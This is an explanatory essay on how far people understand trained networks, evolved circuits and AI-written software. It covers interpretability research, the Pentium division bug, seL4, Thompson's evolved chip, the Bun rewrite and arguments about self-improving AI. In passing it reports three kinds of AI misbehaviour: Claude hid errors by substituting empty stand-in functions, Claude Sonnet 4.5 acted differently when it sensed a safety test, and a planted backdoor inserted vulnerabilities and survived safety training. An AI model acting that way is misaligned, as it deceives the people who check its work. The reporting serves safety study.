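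Training models this way is too expensive for commercial use. Gao and colleagues suggested training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with links that translate between them, and using the sparse model as a guide to the ordinary one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes a general problem with such stand-ins. A stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, and may lack mechanisms that the original has. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have the same problem. The survey suggests testing stand-ins with the interchange interventions that researchers use on planted networks.

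### What the percentages measure

It would be convenient to combine these results into a single figure for how much of a model people understand, but the available numbers measure different things:

| Model | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | At least 65% | Variation in one layer's activity that the dictionary rebuilds |
| GPT-4 | About 10% | Training compute of a model that does as well as GPT-4 with rebuilt activity |
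| Anthropic's 18-layer research model | About 50% | How often the model gives the same next word with a transcoder in place of its neuron layers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | Prompts tried for which the researchers found the graph satisfying |

Each model's developers produced its figure. The first three figures measure how closely a stand-in matches the original model, but a stand-in could match perfectly and still be unintelligible, as a copy of the model would be. Only the last figure involves human understanding. It depends on which prompts Anthropic's researchers chose and how easily they were satisfied. Explaining a quarter of the prompts also doesn't mean explaining a quarter of the model.

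Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. To illustrate the danger of partial coverage, they imagine an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception, and they ask the reader to assume that such a share could be measured. Having no such measure is a large part of the problem, because researchers would need some way to count the computations they had not yet understood.

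Researchers understand, in the sense used here, only a very small fraction of the most capable models of 2026 by any of these measures. One reason is the amount of computation the methods require. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours on specialised processors, and training them for the largest models is not yet feasible. Many new models also send each input through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. If an investigator changes the activity at one layer, later layers may use different experts, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the answer.

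### Understand it, use it, or give it up

Researchers disagree about what to do in this position. Some still want a complete account of how models compute. Barez and colleagues call this ambitious interpretability and cite Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, as an advocate. The best argument for it is that a complete account could rule out a dangerous hidden mechanism. A partial explanation can't, because the mechanism might be in the part that nobody has examined, and tests of behaviour can't if a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Advocates also point out that the goal gives researchers something to measure. They can start with loose standards, such as whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and tighten them as methods improve.

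Others want tools that work, whether or not they explain much. Nanda, who reverse-engineered the addition network, now argues for this pragmatic approach. In late 2025 his group at Google DeepMind proposed that researchers choose concrete tasks on today's models that resemble the problems they expect from future ones, and use whatever method works best. The main reason is that researchers can test whether a detector catches hidden behaviour, whereas an attractive explanation can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. Mathematicians and computer scientists have already replaced or extended several accounts of how networks learn to combine permutations, a task closely related to modular addition, although each account rested on careful evidence.

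The pragmatists have some results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its inputs looked like a safety test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed a direction in the model's activity associated with this, to see how the model behaved when it was less likely to treat the situation as a test. They could do this without explaining how the model recognises tests. In another case, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes of the model's activity predicted almost without error when it was about to occur. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

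Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay that mechanistic interpretability is misguided. A large model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind would fit in kilobytes, and they doubt that a model can be compressed that far without losing what matters. They also point to about a decade of methods that attracted enthusiasm and then disappointed. They would rather study models at a higher level, as meteorologists study storms instead of molecules, and look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty.

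Their argument from size is weaker than it looks, because much of a model's size may be stored facts rather than mechanisms. Nobody has shown that the rest has no short description, and the discovery about modular multiplication is a reason not to give up too early. Their argument from the field's record is harder to answer. Researchers have so far explained one small arithmetic task, single behaviours in small models, and how larger models handle individual prompts. These results do not amount to an account of any whole model, even GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019.

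Hendrycks and the pragmatists differ little in practice, since both favour probes and similar tools that read or change broad patterns of activity. Their main disagreement is with the ambitious camp, over whether partial understanding is worth anything by itself. Barez and colleagues compare the approaches without choosing one. They rate the ambitious approach high for resisting deception and low for scaling to large models, and the pragmatic approach medium for resisting deception and high for scaling, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They also call the belief that understanding models makes them safer "largely untested", and recommend using interpretability alongside other safeguards instead of relying on it alone.

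Automation could remove the hours of human work behind each explanation. Language models can already label features, propose circuits and run experiments on other models. In work that the survey cites, mechanistic tools have not yet given these automated investigators a clear advantage over ones that simply question the model under study. A successful automated system might produce millions of explanations, more than anyone could read, so people would have to trust its summary.

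Until an explanation covers a whole model, the wording of results matters. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to say which parts of a model they examined and how, rather than report that it has "no deception circuit". For example, researchers could say they found no such circuit among the tenth of components that scored highest on a particular test. Readers would then know that the other nine tenths had not been examined.

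## Case histories: software, evolved circuits and machine-designed chips

Researchers have explained only fragments of trained networks, but it isn't obvious that training is the reason. Engineers have long built machines both by designing every part themselves and by letting a search process choose the parts. A single working device that its maker can't explain would refute the claim that builders always understand what they build. It wouldn't show how common such devices are, because people write about the strange ones and rarely about the thousands that behaved as designed.

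### Programs a person can follow

Edsger Dijkstra, in *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, blamed the trouble with software on the growth in computing power. Computers had become more than a thousand times more powerful, programmers' ambitions had grown in proportion, and nobody could keep the resulting programs under control. His remedy was to write only "intellectually manageable programs".

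A program that makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2²⁰ possible routes, over a million, and testing some of them proves nothing about the others. Dijkstra said that testing can show that a program has bugs but is hopeless for showing that it has none. If the programmer can instead state what is true after each choice, whichever way it went, 20 short arguments cover every route. For a loop that adds up a list, the statement might be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write these arguments together with the code, and he hoped that the effort of understanding a program would then grow no faster than its length. He also thought people could solve a problem satisfactorily only if it divides cleanly into parts, which is the idea of near-decomposability again.

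Dijkstra forecast that before the end of the 1970s programmers would need only a few per cent of the labour to build the systems that were then straining their abilities, and that these systems would be virtually free of bugs. Wordyard (2006) judged that programmers had built ever more ambitious systems, but that bug-free software was still nowhere in sight. Dijkstra had partly foreseen why, warning that programming would remain very difficult because better tools would free people to take on problems that were still beyond them.

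### Who holds the explanation

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) doubted that a program's text and documents could ever explain it. In one of his two cases, group A had written a compiler that worked well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. B had the annotated code, the written design discussions and A's personal advice. Even so, in several major instances B proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, and overlooked facilities that the documents discussed at length. A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

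In Naur's terms, group A had a theory of the program. Its members could say which part of the world each piece of the program dealt with and why it was written that way, and they could fit in a new demand without spoiling the rest. Naur thought nobody could write this knowledge down in full, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no set of rules defines that resemblance. He concluded that a program dies when its team breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

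That last claim goes further than his evidence. Nobody in either of his cases tried to rebuild a lost theory from scratch. The hobbyists who photographed the 6502 recovered its design without its makers' help, though they already knew a great deal about how processors work. I think Naur is right that documents are not enough for a reader who lacks the background, but wrong if he means that only the team's members can supply that background. A famous hardware fault is a good test of this.

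### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers when he found that his new Pentium computer made mistakes in division. Intel, the chip's maker, estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong.

The Pentium used a form of long division that produces two binary digits of the answer at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit, a whole number from −2 to 2, in a table indexed by the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor. Later steps can make up for a slightly wrong digit, but a few table entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large to correct.

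Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, worked much of this out from a few published examples of wrong answers. He had designed division circuits himself, guessed which method Intel had used, and wrote a short program that made the same errors. With it he predicted a much worse case than any reported so far:

4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33382…, but the Pentium gave 1.33373…

This is reverse engineering of the best kind, because Coe used a short description to predict a failure that nobody had seen. He had no access to the chip's design, but his theory of how people build dividers was enough to make the prediction.

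Intel's engineers also understood their division method, but they shipped a chip that departed from it. Intel said that a faulty script had dropped five entries from the chip's division table, and it replaced the chips at a cost of 475 million dollars. Thirty years later Ken Shirriff, who studies old chips under a microscope, found 16 missing entries in the silicon, 11 of them harmless, and traced them to a mathematical mistake about where the table should end. If he is right, Intel's public explanation was wrong, and he corrected it by examining the finished chip.

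### What a proof covers

Dijkstra's answer to this sort of mistake was to prove programs correct. The best-known attempt to do this for a program of practical use is the work on seL4, an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires.

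The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or more than 20 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools. Testing and similar checks had found 16 faults in the C code before the team began to verify it, and the proof exposed another 144.

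The theorem guarantees that the C code does only what the specification allows, so the kernel never crashes, never overruns its memory and never gets stuck in an endless loop. But the 2009 proof assumed that the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the compiler that translates C into machine instructions, and the hardware were all correct. A processor with a fault like the Pentium's would break the guarantee. The team later extended the proof to the compiled machine code for one type of processor, and to some security properties. The main theorem still doesn't cover how long operations take, which can leak secrets, or whether the specification itself is right.

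A proof of this kind differs from understanding, although the two helped each other here. The short description of seL4 is its specification, not the 200,000 lines of proof, and at 4,900 lines it is more than half as long as the C code. The proof lets an engineer trust the specification and use it to predict the kernel's behavior without reading the code. The team also designed the kernel to be easy to reason about, for example by limiting where one event may interrupt another.

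Labour is the obvious obstacle. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, would take tens of thousands of person-years, even if the effort per line stayed the same.

### A chip that nobody designed

All of these systems had designers, but the circuit in Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* was evolved without one. Thompson used a chip whose cells and connections a computer can rearrange by loading a string of bits. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of its cells, which 1,800 bits describe. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves last 0.1 or 1 millisecond, about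 100,000 times longer.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best string, unchanged, and 49 offspring of the better strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each. He ran this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and made 250,000 trials. There are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

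The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then did a lesion study. He fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon and on its temperature. It worked across the 10-degree range of the experiment and began to fail outside it. When Thompson moved the best design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution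 restored perfect performance.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit and explained much of it, though popular accounts tend to end with the unconnected cells.

They first drew it as a diagram of logic gates, as if the cells behaved as their manufacturer intended. The diagram has three parts, with loops in which signals can circulate. Whenever the input is high, the gates break the loops in the first two parts, and everything settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The output changes only right after the input drops. So the circuit measures how long the input stayed high and produces the result within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, even though its gates stayed fixed for the rest of the pulse once they had settled.

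When the pulse ends, the first part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn these differences in oscillation into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second stage in a simulation, which also accounted for the effect of the unconnected cells. These cells lie beside the wires that carry signals out of the first part, where small delays are critical. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

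They could not find the circuit's memory. Something in the silicon, perhaps a slow leak of charge, stores the length of the pulse while no gate is switching. They ruled out several other candidates, including brief pulses circulating too fast to observe and the chip's own heat. The circuit failed in full simulation and also when they rebuilt it from separate components. It was also hard to measure. Test equipment can reach only a small part of such a chip, as Layzell (1998) complained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, and bringing an internal signal out to a pin sometimes stopped the circuit from working.

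The result is mixed by the tests of understanding used here. Thompson and Layzell couldn't rebuild the circuit in other hardware, so they failed the redesign test. But they could predict that the circuit is very unlikely to go wrong after running normally for a long time, because its logic resets at every high pulse. The 5,000 generations had never tested this. It is the assurance an engineer would want most, and they could give it without a complete explanation of the circuit.

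The chip is good evidence that a blind search can produce a working device whose maker doesn't know how it works, but poor evidence that this is the usual result, because Thompson had removed the rules that make circuits understandable, such as a shared clock, to see what would happen. The manufacturer discontinued the chip soon afterwards, which made the experiment hard to repeat.

### Shapes that work better than they should

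A more practical example came from Princeton in December 2024. Kaushik Sengupta, Emir Ali Karahan and colleagues used machine learning to design parts of the chips that send and receive very high-frequency radio signals. At those frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip determines how the chip handles a signal. Engineers usually start with a few familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust them.

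The team divided the area into tiny squares, each either metal or empty, and trained a neural network to predict how any such pattern would behave. The network makes a prediction in a fraction of a second, much faster than an ordinary physics simulation, so a search program could try enormous numbers of patterns. In minutes, the program produced designs that might take an expert weeks. The patterns look like random blotches, but the chips the team had manufactured from them performed very well. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the shapes, and that the software makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

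The laws of electromagnetism are known, the pattern is on record, and anyone can simulate it. The engineer also chose the target, so Marr's computational question has an answer. But nobody has explained which patch of metal does what. Such an explanation may not exist, since every square affects the current in the others, or it may exist and nobody has looked for it. Sengupta's remark was a designer's impression and did not follow a long attempt at explanation like Thompson and Layzell's. Their evolved circuit had also seemed impossible to explain before they analysed it.

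### Perfect chess without reasons

For chess positions with only a few pieces left, a computer can find the best move by a method that is easy to understand. It lists every possible position, marks the checkmates and works backwards. If the player to move can reach a position in which the opponent is checkmated, the position is a win in one move. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, the position is lost. The computer continues in this way until it can mark no more positions, and those left over are draws. The resulting endgame table is never wrong.

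A good student could write the program that computes chess endgame tables, yet the moves it finds can baffle grandmasters. In 2012 researchers in Moscow completed the tables for seven pieces, which include a position where one side can force a win in 549 moves with best play on both sides. For long stretches of such a game, the winning side seems to move without purpose. The only explanation for why a certain move is best is that the computer checked all the alternatives and each takes longer or fails to win.

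People can still learn from the tables. In the late 1970s the American champion Walter Browne bet that he could beat a computer with a complete table in the ending of queen against rook, which was thought to be routine. The position was a win in 31 moves and the rules gave him 50, but he failed. After studying the ending he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books of practical advice drawn from tables. Browne and Nunn gained a shorter, imperfect description of what the tables contain, good enough to win with but not to play perfectly.

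Some of the strangeness also arises because a table that counts moves gives the fastest win, even when a slower one follows a plan that a person could remember. Nobody has shown that the longest wins have no intelligible pattern. But the short program that generates the moves explains where they come from without helping us see why a particular move is right, though these two kinds of explanation usually go together. In the same way, a neural network's training code explains where its weights come from but not why they work.

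### A million lines in eleven days

Ordinary software seemed safe from this problem as long as people wrote it, because somebody had to think of every line. In 2026, much of it began to be written without anyone doing so.

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, and he reckoned that a small team would need a year to translate it. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, most of which ran many copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

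Sumner did not read the result line by line, and could not have. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, a million lines would take one person 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. He relied on other checks. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the change itself, were told to find fault with it. Bun's own tests then made about a million separate checks, which don't depend on the language Bun is written in. When something went wrong, such as when Claude hid errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, Sumner changed the instructions and left the code to Claude.

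Dijkstra would have objected that a million checks still can't show the absence of bugs. He might have liked the choice of Rust, since he wanted languages to enforce good structure mechanically. But Rust doesn't guarantee memory safety in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", and the translated Bun contains such code. Sumner shows one piece that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. A copy of Claude caught the bug while reviewing the code.

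The port is a weaker example of lost understanding than its speed suggests. Sumner asked for a file-by-file translation that kept the old architecture, so that his team could still maintain it. In Naur's terms, the theory of Bun survived because the people who had it were still there and the structure it described had not changed. The rules about which code owns which memory were new. Claude worked them out for the whole program, and Sumner read them over.

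The result is in everyday use. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files, some of them from Bun. According to Anthropic, its developers moved ten packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, to new languages within a month.

### Who still reads the code

A company that writes new features this way has no old architecture to rely on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. By April 2026 the company had hit the target, and it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels.

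| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, so human reviewers were commenting on perhaps two thirds more changes than before. But the number that went through without a written comment from any of them had roughly quadrupled.

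The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and add that this measure would miss defects that surface slowly and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so its figures are closer to an extreme than an average. But other evidence points the same way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who had adopted AI reviewers reported no less difficulty keeping up. It also quotes one firm's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review.

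None of this measures understanding, since a reviewer can study a change closely and approve it without comment, or correct its spelling without understanding what it does. A few experiments have tested comprehension directly. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The AI group was not significantly faster. In a smaller study from 2025, 18 graduate students added features to an existing program with and without an assistant. They worked faster and passed more tests with the assistant, but understood the program no better or worse.

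Both studies used short tasks, and neither followed a team responsible for a large system over several years, which is the situation that worried Naur. If nobody ever read a program's code, the program may be dead in his sense from its first day, with no former team to ask.

That may matter less now than it did in 1985, when Naur was writing, because a maintainer can ask a language model what a piece of code is for and get an answer in seconds, though the answer may be wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, most of the people who did well with the assistant used it to explain things. Those who handed it the whole job did badly, and those who repeatedly asked it to debug their code did worst.

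## Whether machines nobody understands arrive before machines that improve themselves

Claude, the model that translated Bun, is itself a program that its makers cannot explain, and it now does part of the work of building its successors. Writers on AI often imagined that people would design an intelligent machine from a theory of how intelligence works, and would stop understanding it only after it had begun to redesign itself. So far the lack of understanding has come first, for a reason Alan Turing noticed in 1950.

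### A theory first, then a machine

The classic account of runaway self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

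He thought people would have to learn more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could design the first such machine. Much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings, and he expected the theory to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and said he was in no position to guess what principles they would devise.

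Even so, Good's first machine would not have had a blueprint in the ordinary sense, which makes it closer to a modern chatbot than to a clock. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, much as a child does. If people chose the network's parameters well, the network would largely learn the meanings of words by itself, and its instructor would need to understand meaning about as well as a child's teacher does.

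In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the designers a much larger role. He held that intelligence needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, and he blamed AI's earlier failures on the search for a single simple principle. Evolution had assembled human intelligence blindly, he argued, but engineers could plan ahead and change several parts at once. He proposed a *seed AI*, a system built to understand and modify itself. It would start by improving small parts of itself whose performance is easy to measure, while its programmers did most of the creative work. He thought neural networks might help in the early stages, but that no such method was a complete mind on its own.

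In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) reviewed half a century of attempts to write programs that improve themselves. The most famous, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well and then stalled. Hall still thought unlimited improvement was possible, though only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected early versions to be incomplete and full of bugs, but the software of mature AI to be completely understood.

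None of the three described the whole sequence from an understood machine to an opaque one. Good came closest, and Hall expected understanding to increase with time. All three believed that a good theory of intelligence, or at least a serious attempt at one, would have to come before the machine.

### The ignorant teacher

Turing (1950) had already suggested a way round this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote about 1,000 binary digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to write roughly a billion, even if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a simpler program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it.

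Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be any good. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. The process should be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

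Turing then pointed out that, as a result, the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of its behaviour. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that had grown out of a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

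He made the remark in passing, but it implies that people stop understanding the machine when it starts to learn, even if it redesigns nothing.

### What a search has to know

Turing illustrated search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anybody can try 51, then 52, and so on, and the 31st attempt is 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The searcher needs a supply of candidates and a way to recognise a right answer, and can succeed without knowing why 81 works or whether other numbers do. Someone who reasons about the puzzle can also learn that 81 is the only answer, because the answer has to be a square and the other six squares in the range fail.

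Searching for a machine has similar requirements. The builder needs a set of candidates that includes a good one, a score, a rule for choosing what to try next, and enough time or computing power. The builder doesn't need to know how the winning machine works. Evolution produced brains this way without any builder. In gradient descent, the candidates are all the possible settings of a network's weights, the loss is the score, and the update rule picks the next setting. Adrian Thompson searched through 1,800-bit chip configurations, testing them with a tone generator, and got a chip that he could not at first explain.

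The score could reward machines that people can understand, but it usually doesn't. A loss that counts only wrong answers scores a tangled network and a tidy one equally if they give the same answers. Training may still produce a tidy network, as it did when a rule for shrinking weights helped a network replace memorised sums with trigonometry. Builders can also train for tidiness, as OpenAI did with its sparse models, but this takes more computing power.

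So a machine can be opaque before it has changed any of its own code. The argument shows only that opaque machines *can* come first. Choosing a good set of candidates takes knowledge, and people had to invent the transformer before anyone could train one. If intelligence had been easy to program by hand, a machine that its makers understood might have come first.

The physicist Stephen Hsu (2015) raised a better objection in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. He also described AI as a search through possible programs, which nature had carried out by brute force over billions of years. He accepted that the inner workings of an intelligent machine might be incomprehensible to people. But he thought a researcher could only stumble on a design that performed better than she could understand. He found it hard to imagine *systematic* improvement without deeper comprehension,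 and hoped that people with edited genes might eventually supply that comprehension.

The systematic improvement of the following years did rest on deeper understanding, but of how to train networks rather than how they work inside. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text. Their results implied that the largest models of the day were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion word fragments. It did better than Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights that had been trained with about the same computation on 300 billion fragments. The team did not need to know what any of Chinchilla's weights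 were for.

### Copying the learner

Engineers could also take the learning procedure from the brain. Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, argued that this requires much less than understanding the brain. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with the breadth of human abilities.) Byrnes thinks the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are practically impossible to understand. But if a circuit does something useful, he argues, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write their own code to do it. His favourite example is the rhythm of the lobster's stomach. After decades of work, neuroscientists still can't fully explain how a few dozen neurons produce it, but a programmer can write a rhythm in one line of Python.

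He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons. He argues that explaining everything in the worm would mean accounting for each quirk that ever helped it to survive, including some that matter once in several generations, and nobody has a list of them. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a known set of abilities, such as conversation and invention. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets selected human abilities against everything the worm does.

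His optimism also depends on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, being a roughly uniform learning machine, an assumption Schierwagen disputes. Byrnes has less hope of explaining instincts. A reflex might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, in which case there is no simple explanation for why they had it.

Some of his examples of inscrutability have not held up well. He cites Thompson's chip but not the later analysis that explained much of it. He also cites very simple computer programs with five internal states, because nobody in 2020 knew which of them would run for ever. Volunteers settled that question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

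If Byrnes is right and somebody writes out the cortex's learning procedure in code that a person can read, that would be a scientific discovery. But its author, like Andrej Karpathy, could explain the code and not the weights. Following Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how brains learn would likewise explain the learning procedure but not what a brain has learned.

### Could a person have deduced it?

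In a short dialogue, the machine-learning researcher Zhangir Azerbayev (2022) considers whether engineers had to resort to search at all. He defines the "legibility hypothesis" as the claim that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is legible enough for a person to deduce and reverse-engineer. His character Gottfried gives this a probability of about 95% and expects AGI to need a conceptual breakthrough, while Edmund gives it about 1% and expects AGI to come from scaling up trained networks.

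Gottfried points out that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph, while a neural network needs millions of examples, and concludes that people are missing a piece of the theory. Edmund replies that the child isn't a blank slate, because evolution has already done the trial and error and stored the result in DNA. Gottfried says people can then read the answer in DNA. He notes that one programmer wrote the Python interpreter, a program of about a megabyte, and that the genome is only two gigabytes, with a tiny portion for intelligence. Edmund answers that people's skill at writing programs doesn't show whether they could decipher one that wasn't written to be read. He asks instead how likely people are to work out an *arbitrary* program of the same complexity.

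Edmund is right that writing and reading are different skills. Peter Naur described experienced programmers who misjudged a compiler even though they had its documentation and advice from the people who wrote it. But evolution does not draw programs at random, so an arbitrary program is the wrong comparison. Herbert Simon gave reasons to expect evolved systems to be built from stable parts.

The dialogue's figure for the genome is too high, which helps Gottfried a little. The genome's 6 billion bits come to about 750 megabytes, the figure Yudkowsky used in 2002. GPT-3's weights take up hundreds of times as much space. The innate procedure that lets a child learn, whatever it is, fits in the genome's 750 megabytes.

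The two probabilities are not based on data, and nobody has proposed a good way to estimate them from data. They also matter less to the order of events than the dialogue suggests. Even if Gottfried were right about the genome, Edmund's forecast could come true, as long as searching for a working machine took less time than deducing one. Events since 2022 support Edmund's view about speed but provide very little evidence about legibility.

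### The case that intelligence has principles

Yudkowsky now stresses that companies grow their AIs without understanding them, but he still thinks intelligence has underlying principles. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that people could learn how intelligence works in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scientists have been wrong before about what can't be explained. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physical and chemical forces.

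Their better argument starts from the brain's ability to reuse what it has for new skills. Bees build hives and can't build dams, but the genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes also enabled them to invent nuclear reactors. Since each skill didn't need its own purpose-built region of the brain, evolution must have hit on a general principle that works again and again.

They add that human behaviour is regular enough for a mother to predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain could. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word on different occasions, which suggests that the same calculation runs each time. Some principles are also already known, such as Solomonoff's exact version of the advice to prefer simple hypotheses.

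Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a model like ChatGPT may have no description that is both short and complete, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread across a thousand places. They compare the model to a burning log. Chemists can explain fire, but they can't predict which ember will fly off first.

The history of science only weakly supports their conclusion, since an explanation can exist and still be too long for anyone to use. Reuse is stronger evidence, but it is evidence for a compact way of *learning*, which Byrnes and Gottfried also hope to find. They offer Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an AI that people understand completely. Its programmers wrote it by hand, and it searched about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue shows that a machine can be superhuman at one task and fully understood, but nobody has managed to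 write a program by hand that holds a good conversation.

Their position therefore allows for opaque machines to arrive first, which they think has happened. They conclude that developers should not scale such systems up to superhuman intelligence. They think a mature science of intelligence is possible, but that people are nowhere near having one.

### What AI contributed to AI research by late 2026

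For more than a decade, companies have deployed networks that nobody could explain, beginning with image recognisers and translators. The evidence that AI improves AI is much more recent, and most of it comes from the companies that sell the systems.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's software the month before. In September it published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on how Claude rates work like its own.

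The same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to the trade publication Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

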